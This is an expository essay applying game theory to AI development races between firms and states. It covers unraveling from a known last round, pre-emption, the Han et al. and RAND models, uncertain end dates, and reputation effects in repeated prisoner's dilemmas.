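So far, the race has lasted a fixed number of rounds. Suppose instead that it ends when a developer completes 12 steps, and that a developer completes 1 step a round by restraining and 1.5 by racing, the speeds used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The race then lasts 12 rounds if both developers always restrain and 8 if both always race. Backward induction still works if both know how many steps remain, but they must reason back from the 12th step instead of from a fixed last round.

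In the running example, a shorter race makes racing less attractive, at least for patient developers, even though it leaves less time for retaliation. A developer that races from the start against grim trigger earns 16 + V if the race lasts 12 rounds regardless, but only 12 + V if its racing ends the race after 8, because it misses four rounds that would each have been worth 1.

Impatience changes this. If a developer values a payoff one round away at 0.9 of its face value, a prize of 200 is worth about 96 at the start when it arrives in round 8, and about 63 when it arrives in round 12. For this developer, getting the prize earlier outweighs losing the missing rounds whenever V is more than about 9.

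### Pre-emption needs no last round

Fear of being second can start a rush even in a race with no last round. Economists call this pre-emption. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each adopt a new technology once. Adoption gets cheaper over time, which is a reason to wait, but the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows.

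Suppose going first is worth 1 for every year a firm has waited, up to a maximum of 10, and going second is always worth 6. Each firm would like to go first in year 10. If one plans to, the other does better by going slightly earlier, which gives its rival a reason to go earlier still. The undercutting stops at year 6, when going first is worth no more than going second, so both firms end up with 6. Hoppe's survey of such models, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), explains that this happens because the firms can't commit to a date. If they could, the first firm to adopt would wait longer and earn more than the second.

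Both arguments run backward in time, so they are easy to confuse. Unraveling starts in the last round, where nobody has a future to protect, and reaches the first round however small the temptation. Pre-emption starts at the most profitable date to move and goes back only as far as moving first is still worth something. Steg (2018), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, describes an early phase of Fudenberg and Tirole's game in which both firms are content to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can adopt late together.

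Pre-emption seems to happen in real markets. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers deciding whether to install offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspaper firms had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than a firm that still had a competitor.

What rivals could do about a rush depends on whether it comes from unraveling or pre-emption. Hiding the end date might stop unraveling, but it wouldn't stop two states from rushing if each is afraid of being second. A rush also doesn't show that the rivals have reasoned back from a last round. A government that speeds up its AI program because another government might reach the prize first is pre-empting, and it may have no view about when the race will end.

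### The race model of Han and colleagues

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), uses neither kind of backward reasoning. It assumes that the race takes *W* steps. A developer that holds back completes one step a round, and one that races completes *s* steps, so it needs *W*/*s* rounds. The first developer to finish wins a prize *B*, and developers who tie for first split it.

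Each round also brings in market income *b*, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed, and restraint costs *c* per round. A developer that races in every round loses everything with probability *p_r*, and racing half the time halves that risk. In the model, a developer may also be caught racing, in which case it loses its income for that round.

The main example sets *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If nobody discovers the racing, the row developer's income in each round is as follows.

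| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Developer races** | 2.4 | 2 |

*Humans Are More Diverse* gives language models the same payoffs. Unlike in the running example, two developers who race earn more in every round than two who restrain. Only the risk of losing everything can make mutual restraint better for them.

The prize matters more when the race is shorter. A prize of *B* = 10,000 spread over *W* = 100 steps is worth 100 per step, far more than the market income of 4. Spread over a million steps, it is worth only 0.01 per step. In a short race, market income and the cost of restraint are therefore small enough to ignore.

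Han and colleagues score each strategy by its average payoff per round, so finishing sooner raises the score. When two developers both show restraint, each gets *B*/(2*W*) per round. The next table scales payoffs so that this amount equals 1.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) | *s*(1 − *p_r*) |

A developer that races against restraint wins the whole prize instead of half, wins it *s* times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − *p_r*. When both race, they split the prize. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both than mutual racing when 1 > *s*(1 − *p_r*), or

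*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The developers don't calculate their best choice. They belong to a population in which each tends to copy others who are doing better. Under this rule, the strategy that tends to spread is the one that earns more when a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. Restraint then earns ½ on average, and racing earns 3*s*(1 − *p_r*)/2. Restraint spreads only if

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

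Between these two thresholds, everyone would be better off with restraint, yet racing spreads. For *s* = 1.5, this range runs from a risk of 1/3 to 7/9. At a risk of 0.6, for example, developers earn 0.6 if they all race and 1 if none do. But when half of them race, the racers earn 0.9 and the others 0.5, so developers copy the racers.

The same table shows that only part of this range is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is above 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 2/3 in the example, a developer whose rival restrains does better to restrain too, so the game is a stag hunt. Racing still spreads when the risk is between 2/3 and 7/9, because restraint earns nothing against a racer. But mutual restraint is an equilibrium there, so backward induction wouldn't force rational players to race.

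When the risk of disaster is below 1/3, racing is better for the developers as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm. But their measure of welfare counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also hurt the public, restraint would be worthwhile at lower risks.

### Short races and long ones

Some developers in the model restrain in the first round and then copy whatever their rival did in the round before. In a short race against a rival that always races, they fall behind in the first round and never catch up, so they lose the prize as surely as if they had restrained throughout. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports simulations of a race with *W* = 100 and *s* = 1.5. At a disaster risk of 0.75, the population spent 81 percent of the time made up of developers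 who always race, but at a risk of 0.9 it spent almost none of the time that way.

Copying works much better in a long race, where one lost round hardly matters. If racing goes undetected, the formulas in *To regulate or not* imply that developers who copy their rivals can displace racers at any risk above 0.25, while developers who restrain themselves unconditionally need a risk above about 0.64. With these payoffs, developers do better if they all race when the risk is below 0.5, so there can be too much restraint.

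These results resemble the unraveling argument, since reciprocity fails when the finish is near but not when it is distant. However, they don't depend on backward induction. Racing wins in the short race because the prize is large and the lead lasts. No developer in the model looks ahead to the last round, and none can follow the obvious plan of showing restraint until that round and then racing. Stafford and Trager criticize the model for leaving out strategic choice.

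A later restatement of the model, in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), has no known last round. Each round leads to another with probability ω, so the race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, or 100 rounds when ω = 0.99. The model depends little on a known end because its developers copy success rather than look ahead to a last round.

Other versions change who competes and what happens to those who race:

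- With more developers, racing spreads at higher risks. For *N* developers, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(*N* · *H_N* · *s*), where *H_N* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five developers and *s* = 1.5 it is 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who always races. The lower threshold stays at 1/3.
- Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, let developers compete only with their neighbors in a network. A regular grid made almost no difference, but racing became much less common in networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few.
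- Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added rewards and punishments. Punishment could slow down developers who race, but it could also suppress useful innovation.
- *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) punishes only developers who promise restraint and then break the promise. In short races, this led to good outcomes in all the scenarios it considered.

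In the original model, the number of steps is fixed regardless of what the developers do. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, since unsafe work, if discovered, could set the whole field back and lengthen the race. A developer that expected such setbacks would have less reason to think racing brings the prize closer.

### Whether winning would be decisive

All of this assumes that winning settles the rivalry, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. One reason is that AI may improve gradually, with no single step that gives its owner control over everyone else. In their example, a state at level 30 of AI capability might dominate a rival at level 15, but a rival only slightly behind might be able to defend itself. Finishing first would then settle the rivalry only if the winner had a large lead.

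Large leads may be hard to get and hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work suggesting that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, partly because a follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's. A follower might also steal the leader's model. They put AI companies' security in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where the highest level can withstand the most determined state attackers. Even a large lead in software might not bring quick military dominance, since armies also need many drones and other weapons that take time to build.

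The main reply is that self-improving AI could quickly widen a short lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that winning would be worth much, but a weaker one to expect the rivals to meet again, because an AI takeover would end their dealings too.

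They summarize their case by changing the payoffs in the racers' prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint stays at 3, while mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the risks. Racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because victory may not be decisive, and restraining alone stays at 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a developer facing a restrained rival gets 3 whether it races or not.

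But racing is never worse in this table, and it is better if the rival races. A developer with even slight doubts that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The table supports restraint only if a developer is certain that its rival will hold back, or if its own restraint makes the rival more likely to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for the second possibility. They deny that the United States and China were already in a race to AGI when they wrote, and they think that starting one could provoke the other side.

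The change still matters for unraveling because, if the last round had these payoffs, mutual restraint would be a second equilibrium. The developers could then promise it as a reward for earlier restraint, as they could with joint inspection. That promise would be fragile, since the smallest extra gain from winning would break the tie.

Commercial history offers some evidence that whoever is first can still lose the lead. Hoppe reports research on 50 markets in which late entrants did better on average than pioneers, and almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier research had made pioneers look more successful, partly because it left out those that failed. However, none of these pioneers could forbid others to enter the market, while a decisive advantage in AI would let its holder do so. The evidence is therefore more useful for companies competing over products than for states worried about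 conquest.

There may also be more than one prize. According to The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, there are hundreds of AI races, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware. Han and colleagues note that AGI may require solutions to several smaller problems, each with its own race. A company that loses one of these races can still compete in the next.

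### If the loser keeps a future

When the loser survives as a serious rival, the prize round is not the last round. Suppose the developers know when the prize will arrive but will keep meeting afterward with no known end, and both follow grim trigger with δ = 0.9. A developer that races alone in the prize round immediately gains 2 + V/2. It then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss worth 18 at the time of the prize. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the prize is 20, since racing gains only 12, but the developer races if the prize is 200, since the gain is then 102.

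So a surviving loser can stop the unraveling, but only if the prize is modest compared with what the rivals still have to gain from each other and the loser is strong enough for its retaliation to hurt the winner. If the winner's advantage lets it ignore retaliation, the loss of 18 shrinks toward zero, even though the loser is still in business.

A series of prizes works the same way as long as the rivals don't know which will be the last. If they know that the tenth prize ends their rivalry, they have nothing left to protect once they reach it, and each can foresee this when competing for the ninth. Smaller prizes along the way would then only add more rounds to which the same reasoning applies.

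## Races whose end date is uncertain

Few rivals in a technology race know which round will be the last. Suppose that after each round of the running example, a breakthrough ends the race with a fixed probability *q*, the arrival chance, which both developers know. With *q* = 0.1, the race lasts ten rounds on average, the same length as the race that unravels from a known end. But neither developer ever reaches a round it knows is the last, when it would have nothing left to protect. If the race survives its first ten rounds, the developers can expect ten more, and the same is true after fifty.

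### A chance of ending works like impatience

The developers collect a payoff one round away only if the race gets that far, which happens with probability *p* = 1 − *q*. It gets two rounds further with probability *p*², and so on. A discount factor produces the same weights, and Benoît and Krishna point out that it can be read as the probability that the race continues. So *p* can replace δ in the calculation for the endless race. With no prize at the end, two developers who follow grim trigger each expect 3/*q* from restraint, and a developer that races first expects 5 + *p*/*q*. Restraint is at least as good as racing whenever *q* is ½ or less, so without a prize it can survive even in a race that lasts two rounds on average.

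A developer discounts a future payoff both for impatience and for the chance that the race ends first, and the two discounts multiply. If it values a payoff one round away at 0.9 of its face value, and the race continues to that round with probability *p*, it needs 0.9*p* to be at least ½, so it can tolerate an arrival chance of up to 0.44.

### The largest prize that restraint can bear

If the developer who is ahead when the race ends also wins a prize *V*, two developers who always restrain finish tied, so each expects 3/*q* + *V*/2.

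With a carried lead, a developer that races alone in one round wins the whole prize, so it expects 5 + *p*/*q* + V. Restraint is at least as good when

V ≤ 4/*q* − 8.

If only the final round counts, racing alone wins the whole prize only if the race happens to end in that round, which has probability *q*. Otherwise the rival retaliates and the two finish level. Racing then adds *q*V/2 to a developer's expected share of the prize, instead of V/2, and the condition becomes

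V ≤ (4 − 8*q*)/*q*².

| Arrival chance *q* | Average length in rounds | Largest V with a carried lead | Largest V if only the final round counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 192 | 9,600 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 72 | 1,440 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 320 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No other punishment would raise these limits, because grim trigger already harms a developer as much as its rival can. By racing in every round, a developer can guarantee itself at least 1 per round and never finish behind a rival it started level with.

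In the carried-lead column, the limit on the prize, 4/*q* − 8, is always less than four-thirds of 3/*q*, the total a developer expects to earn by restraining until the race ends. Restraint therefore fails when the prize is worth much more than those earnings, however distant the end is. A slower race helps only because it gives the rivals more to lose before it ends. If only the final round counts, the limit grows roughly with the square of the race's length, and restraint can hold even when the prize is many times larger than the earnings from the race itself.

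With V = 200, for example, restraint holds only if the chance of arrival in each round is below about 0.019 when leads carry over, which means a race of at least 52 rounds on average. If only the final round counts, a chance of 0.12 is low enough, which means about eight rounds. Progress in AI accumulates, which favors the stricter figure, but followers can copy leaders, so a one-round lead may not last for fifty rounds. Most technologies probably fall between the two columns. With the prize of 100 and one-in-five chance of stopping used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, restraint in the running example would fail by a wide margin.

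Racing might also bring the breakthrough sooner. If *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.15 once somebody races, a developer that starts racing has fewer rounds left to earn anything, and the carried-lead limit rises from 32 to about 39. For patient developers, this slightly favors restraint, as it did in the race with a fixed number of steps.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy research organization RAND, uses a random end date to study the race between two countries.

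The analysis begins with a race of one round that is certain to produce AGI. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. Each has an even chance of being first if both show restraint or both race. If only one races, the other still wins with probability *x*, which is less than ½. If either country races, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* represents catastrophes such as losing control of the system.

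Take A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3. A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7. This is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, and it costs *c*. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if the inequality points the other way. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases. Once the rival races, the country will pay *c* whatever it does, so racing gains it 16 no matter how terrible the catastrophe. This depends on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the simplifications they would like to relax.

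In the version with many rounds, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. If it fails to arrive, the countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and play again. This return is C for each country if both showed restraint and D if both raced. If only one raced, it gets F and the other gets E.

Suppose first that each country must choose once and stick to its choice until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

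((0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*)(1 − *p*)/*p* < C − F.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a high *p* makes cooperation easier because interim returns then matter more. That is true only if restraint yields more than lone racing in the meantime (C > F). If a lone racer also sells more products, a long wait for AGI increases the temptation to race. With C = 4 and F = 6, for instance, restraint is an equilibrium only if *c* exceeds 16 and *p* is low enough. If *c* = 20, *p* must be below two-thirds.

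Retaliation reverses this. If both countries follow grim trigger, the RAND condition for restraint, with its terms rearranged, is

*c* + (C − D)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *p*(F − D).

The left side contains the catastrophe that restraint avoids and the interim returns it protects. The right side contains a country's gain from racing alone for one round, which is a better chance at AGI if it arrives in that round and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

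If D = 1, E = 0 and the other numbers stay the same, the condition becomes *c* + 3*p*/(1 − *p*) > 16 − 11*p*. When *c* is 2, restraint requires *p* to be above about 0.68, so the race must last a little over three rounds on average. When *c* is 10, *p* only has to exceed about 0.38. Both values of *c* are below 16, so in a single round the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma with either one.

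These thresholds assume that a country's lead disappears after each round, and they are higher if leads last. If racing alone for one round gave a country a 0.7 chance of being first whenever AGI arrived, the factor (1 − *p*) in front of the prize term would drop out, and restraint would need *p* above 0.86 for *c* = 2 and above 0.77 for *c* = 10. The gap between the two cases widens as the prize grows. With A = 1,000 and *c* = 2, restraint needs a race of about nine rounds on average if leads disappear and about 67 if they last.

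The model also assumes that *p* is the same in every round, whether or not the countries race, and that both countries have the same complete information about payoffs, risks and timing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that *p* may rise as knowledge accumulates, and that real governments may have private information or interpret the same evidence differently. These assumptions matter more than the exact thresholds, because relaxing them can remove the benefit of an uncertain end date.

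Not every model of repeated rivalry favors restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, starts from a single round in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play, "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes competition fiercer. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate for both sides.

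### When uncertainty doesn't help

Suppose the race has a 10% chance of ending after each round, but both developers know it can't last beyond round 100. Only about one race in 34,000 will get that far. Both developers would race in round 100, so restraint in round 99 would earn nothing in return, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Two developers who exactly maximize their payoffs will therefore race from round 1, even though they will almost certainly never reach round 100.

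Hiding the end date from one or both developers wouldn't change this, as long as the limit of 100 rounds remains common knowledge. Suppose there were a last round in which either developer might still show restraint, given anything it could have heard about the end date. Its rival would race in every later round regardless, so the developer would do better to race in that round.

Developers who ignore tiny gains would easily avoid this unraveling. Seen from round 1, the gain from racing in round 99 is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Unraveling is therefore a much less convincing prediction when it starts from a remote latest date than when it starts from a date that both developers expect to reach.

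A forecast that looks ordinary can imply a latest possible end date. Suppose both developers are sure that the breakthrough will come within ten rounds and consider each round equally likely. The chance that it comes in a given round, if it hasn't already, is 1/10 in the first round, 1/5 in the sixth and 1/2 in the ninth. The tenth round, if they reach it, is certain to be the last. Restraint therefore unravels as completely as if they knew the date, even though they feel quite unsure about the timing.

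Most forecasters would allow some chance that the breakthrough comes later than any date they could name, so the race has no last possible round. It may still unravel. Suppose both developers know that the breakthrough will have a 0.8 chance of arriving in each round from round 30 on. A developer that races alone in round 30 gains 2 immediately. It would then lose 2 a round to retaliation, but on average only a quarter of a round remains after that. Both therefore race from round 30 on. Since both can foresee this, the unraveling starts in round 29, which becomes the last round in which restraint could have earned anything.

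Unraveling is certain only if the arrival chance, *q*, stays above ¾. Without a prize, mutual restraint fails once *q* stays above ½, but between ½ and ¾ the developers can still take turns, with one racing while the other holds back. Holding back lowers a developer's payoff by 1 now and raises it from 1 to 5 in the next round, which is worthwhile if *p* is at least ¼. Taking turns is hardly safe, but the developers could promise it as a reward for earlier restraint, just as they could promise joint inspection.

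A prize sharply lowers these thresholds. If V = 200 and only the final round counts, mutual restraint fails when the arrival chance *q* stays above 0.12, and taking turns fails when it stays above about 0.15. At *q* = 0.15, the race would still last six or seven more rounds on average. Cooperation can therefore break down, as it would in a last round, well before anyone expects the race to end.

Without a prize, a high arrival chance rules out restraint only if it stays high. The chance might jump to 0.6 for one round, perhaps because a promising method is about to be tested, and then drop to 0.1 for good if the method fails. The developers would then have a 40 percent chance of facing ten more rounds on average, in each of which restraint is worth 2 more than mutual racing. That prospect is worth 8, which outweighs the gain of 2 from racing now, so they can restrain even in the round when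 the chance is 0.6.

Unraveling also requires the date to be predictable. If a permanent jump could come after any round, with the same small chance each time, the developers can't know in advance which round is the last before it. They race once the jump has happened, but until then they can treat it as one more way for restraint to end and add its chance to *q*.

Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the outcome depends only on the payoffs. Each player gets 2 if both show restraint and 0 if both race, while a player who shows restraint alone gets −3. The chance of another round falls steadily toward ½ without ever reaching it. If a player who races alone gets 5, restraint requires a continuation probability of at least 0.6. The probability eventually falls below this, so the players race from the start, however slow the decline. If a player who races alone gets 4, restraint requires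 a probability of only ½, so it can last forever. Neither game has a last round, and the timing is the same in both. Benoît and Krishna take this as evidence that asking whether a game is finite or infinite is of limited use.

In Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, the probability that the game continues for another round shrinks to zero. This might describe a technology that becomes more certain to arrive with every year of research. If players have only a few options, such as holding back or racing, and a single round has only one equilibrium, the game unravels. Whenever players depart from that equilibrium, at least one of them could gain at least some fixed amount by switching actions, and future rounds eventually become too unlikely to outweigh that gain.

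Restraint can survive if it comes in degrees and payoffs change smoothly. Near the single-round equilibrium, halving restraint halves its benefit but cuts the temptation to cheat to about a quarter. Players can therefore keep reducing their restraint as another round becomes less likely, and the little that remains still gives them something to lose in earlier rounds. Bernheim and Dasgupta found that this works only if the continuation probability δ*ₜ* declines slowly enough that the sum of 2^(−*t*) ln δ*ₜ* over all rounds stays finite.

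The probability that the race continues can fall to a tenth of its previous value every round and still count as falling "slowly", but a probability that is squared every round (½, ¼, 1/16, 1/256) falls too fast. The result doesn't prevent unraveling in the running example, even if restraint can vary by degree. Halving a small degree of restraint only about halves the temptation to abandon it, so the temptation and the benefit of restraint shrink at about the same rate. Future rounds eventually become too unlikely for their benefit to outweigh the temptation.

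### Rivals who don't share a horizon

So far, both developers have had the same information about when the race ends. For restraint to unravel from a known last round, each must also know that the other knows the date, and so on, for about as many layers of knowledge as there are rounds. Removing some of those layers can restore restraint, even if both developers know almost exactly when the race will end.

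Suppose the same process as before, with *q* = 0.1, fixes the breakthrough date in advance, and Ann and Bob each get a hint about it. Ann learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains the last round. Bob learns the same about 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on, or learns that the race will last only one round. If the last round is 10, Ann hears "9 or 10" and Bob hears "10 or 11", so each knows the length of the race to within one round.

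They can nevertheless restrain until one of them is certain that the current round is the last. In round 9, Ann knows that the last round is either 9 or 10. If it is 9, Bob has heard "8 or 9", so he knows this is the last round and will race. If it is 10, Bob has heard "10 or 11" and will restrain both now and in round 10, when Ann can race against him. She puts the chance that the last round is 10 at 47 percent. Restraining now earns her 0.47 × (3 + 5), or 3.8 on average, while racing now earns her 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × (5 + 1), or 3.4, so she restrains. The margin is even smaller in round 8, at 6.8 for restraining against 6.5 for racing, but in earlier rounds the case for restraint is stronger.

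The unraveling can't start because Ann and Bob have no common knowledge of a last possible round. Ann knows the race will end by round 10. But Bob thinks it might end in round 11, in which case Ann would have heard "11 or 12" and would think that Bob might have heard "12 or 13". This reasoning extends to ever later rounds, even though Ann and Bob each know a round by which the race will be over.

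Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that much smaller gaps in knowledge are enough for cooperation. In his setting the players always know the number of rounds *T* to within a fixed margin, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly. This exact knowledge is mutual up to order ε*T*, which means that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on for ε*T* layers. With 100 rounds and ε = 0.05, that is five layers. The probability that *T* strays from its average is exponentially small. His earlier paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, shows that even with a margin of a single round, players can come close to any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone.

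Five layers of knowledge are a lot by everyday standards, but they support only a few steps of backward reasoning.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies two partners who each know their own exit date but not the other's. The partnership ends when either leaves. In each period, each partner chooses whether to shirk or to work, which helps the other but lowers their own payoff in that period. If the exit dates are independent, the partners can cooperate until one of them reaches their last period. A partner with two periods left still works, because the other probably expects to stay longer and will work in the next period if nobody shirks in this one.

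Cooperation is harder to sustain when partners are likely to leave on the same date. Suppose working lowers a partner's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 5. If the chance that both leave on the same date is 3/7 or more, the simple plan fails, because a partner with two periods left thinks the other is too likely to shirk tomorrow anyway for work today to be worthwhile. Salmi shows that a more complicated plan works for almost any chance short of certainty. Under this plan, the partners begin to shirk at random as their exit approaches. Each period without shirking is evidence that the other has longer to stay, which makes it worthwhile to keep working.

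The same method applies to a single end date that each partner may or may not have learned, a case closer to a technology race. With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5, Salmi's equations imply that partners who each have a 90 percent chance of knowing the date can cooperate fully until the last five periods. If the chance is 99 percent, they can do so until the last 11 periods, and at 99.9 percent, until the last 15. Each tenfold drop in the chance that a partner doesn't know the date therefore ends full cooperation only about five periods earlier.

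### Private timelines in a technology race

Like Ann and Bob, AI developers have private views about when a breakthrough will come, and they probably have no common knowledge of a latest possible date. The largest difference between the two cases is the prize.

A prize gives Ann a reason to fear Bob's hint. If he learns first that the current round is the last, he will race while she restrains, and he will win everything. With an arrival chance of 0.1 and no hints, restraint can hold for prizes up to 320 if only the final round counts. Once each developer knows the length to within a round, their plan can hold only for prizes up to 12. If a lead carries over between rounds, the limit drops from 32 to 0.6. Restraint can therefore remain possible when the end date is nearly known, provided that knowledge is private, but only for much smaller prizes than when neither developer has a hint.

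The models also assume that the players agree on how each of them got their information, so Ann knows what hints Bob could have received and how likely each was. Competing companies and governments often don't know what their rivals might have been told, let alone agree on how likely each possibility was.

Another obstacle is that the rivals' information may converge. Salmi expects cooperation to fail if players learn each other's exit dates by waiting, because the phase of random shirking would then start earlier and earlier. Technology rivals hire each other's staff and study each other's products. If everyone can see the signs of an approaching breakthrough, the rivals' private timelines will converge when differences between them would most help sustain cooperation.

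Rivals may also disagree about the arrival chance rather than the date. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study players who don't know how patient the other is. A developer that expects AGI soon behaves much like an impatient player. For grim trigger to work, each player must be patient enough and think it likely enough that the other will cooperate. The other's willingness to cooperate depends on what they believe about the first player, and so on without end.

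Maor and Solan found that more patient players need less confidence in the other player. In the running example, a developer whose rival will either follow grim trigger or always race should show restraint if the chance of grim trigger is at least *q*/(2 − 3*q*). A developer that puts *q* at 0.1 needs only 6 percent confidence that its rival follows grim trigger, while one that puts *q* at 0.4 needs 50 percent. A prize of 20 with a carried lead, though well within the limit of 32, raises the confidence required at *q* = 0.1 from 6 to 65 percent. So if one side believes AGI is near and the other suspects that it does, restraint can end on both sides.

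Secrecy about timelines usually comes with secrecy about progress, which is more directly harmful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that see each other's capabilities only after a delay, when those capabilities are deployed. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for the two to hold back together.

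Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain in the running example. Suppose a rival notices racing only after *k* rounds. Without a prize, restraint then requires *p^k* to be at least ½. The highest arrival chance (1 − *p*) that allows restraint is 0.5 if the rival notices after one round, 0.29 after two and 0.16 after four. A developer that hides its work may keep its rival uncertain about the end date, but it also gives the rival less reason to believe that it is holding back.

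## Doubt about the rival as a source of restraint

Like uncertainty about the end date, doubt about what the rival is like can keep a race from unraveling, even if both developers know which round is last.

A developer may be nearly sure that its rival is selfish and maximizes only its own total payoff, but allow a small chance that the rival is a reciprocal type, committed to answering restraint with restraint and racing with racing, whatever the payoffs. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish players will then show restraint for most of a long race. The number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the race. Only one of the two players needs to have this doubt.

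### Why selfish players imitate reciprocal ones

The reciprocal type in the proof plays tit-for-tat: it restrains in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. The reasoning is easier to follow with a less forgiving type. Suppose Ann and Bob face a 100-round race with no prize. Both are selfish. Bob knows this about Ann, but Ann thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob is committed to grim trigger.

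If Bob races early, Ann will know that he is selfish, and both will race from then on. He does better to imitate the committed type until round 99 and then race, which earns him 5 because Ann is still holding back. Waiting until round 100 would not earn him 5, because Ann will race in that round whatever she believes about him.

Ann can foresee this and still prefers to restrain in round 99. Over the last two rounds, restraining and then racing earns her 3 + 5 if Bob is committed and 0 + 1 if he isn't, or 4.5 on average. Racing in both rounds earns her 5 + 1 or 1 + 1, or 4 on average. She also prefers to restrain in round 98, because racing then would earn her 7 over the last three rounds instead of 7.5. So both restrain for the first 98 rounds, and in a race of 1,000 rounds they would restrain for the first 998.

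Ann will restrain in the second-to-last round only if she puts the chance that Bob is committed to restraint at one-third or more. If her estimate starts lower, Bob has to build a reputation. Suppose it starts at 10 percent. If a selfish Bob would always restrain before the second-to-last round, as a committed Bob would, Ann learns nothing from his restraint and her estimate stays at 10 percent. It can rise only if a selfish Bob would sometimes have raced by then.

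Suppose her estimate of the probability that Bob is trustworthy has reached 20 percent, and she expects a selfish Bob to race in the current round with 50 percent probability. If he restrains, she raises her estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third. Near the end, a selfish Bob has to choose at random whether to race, and every round in which he restrains makes him look more trustworthy. If neither player has raced before the last round, each player who is selfish races then.

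Kreps and colleagues call the play near the end complex and don't describe it in full. Instead, they prove that it can't extend far back into the race. Suppose *n* rounds remain and Ann puts the chance that Bob plays tit-for-tat at *m*. In the running example, counting only what each player earns above the 1 per round from mutual racing, the proof goes as follows:

- Ann can restrain until Bob races and then race for the rest of the game. This earns her 2 per round if Bob is reciprocal and costs her at most 1 if he isn't, so she can expect at least 2*mn* − 1. If she raced in the previous round, she first has to make peace, but she can still expect at least 2*m*(*n* − 1) − 2.
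- A selfish Bob who copies Ann's moves never finishes more than 5 behind her, so he can expect at least 2*m*(*n* − 1) − 7.
- If Bob races while Ann holds back, he gains at most 4 and reveals that he is selfish, so he gains nothing afterward. If he keeps copying her, he loses at most 1 in this round and can expect at least 2*m*(*n* − 2) − 7 from the others.

Copying is therefore better for Bob whenever *n* is greater than 6/*m* + 2. If *m* is 0.1, he is sure to copy the reciprocal type as long as more than 62 rounds remain. Ann has little reason to race against a rival who copies her, since racing once and then making peace earns her 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3. From these two facts, the proof shows that racing occurs in fewer than 330 rounds, even in a race of a million rounds. In equilibria that can't be improved for both players at once, nobody races until at most 63 rounds remain.

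These limits are loose. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, the rival is certain to be reciprocal, so the selfish player should race only in the last round, but their formula allows racing in the last ten rounds.

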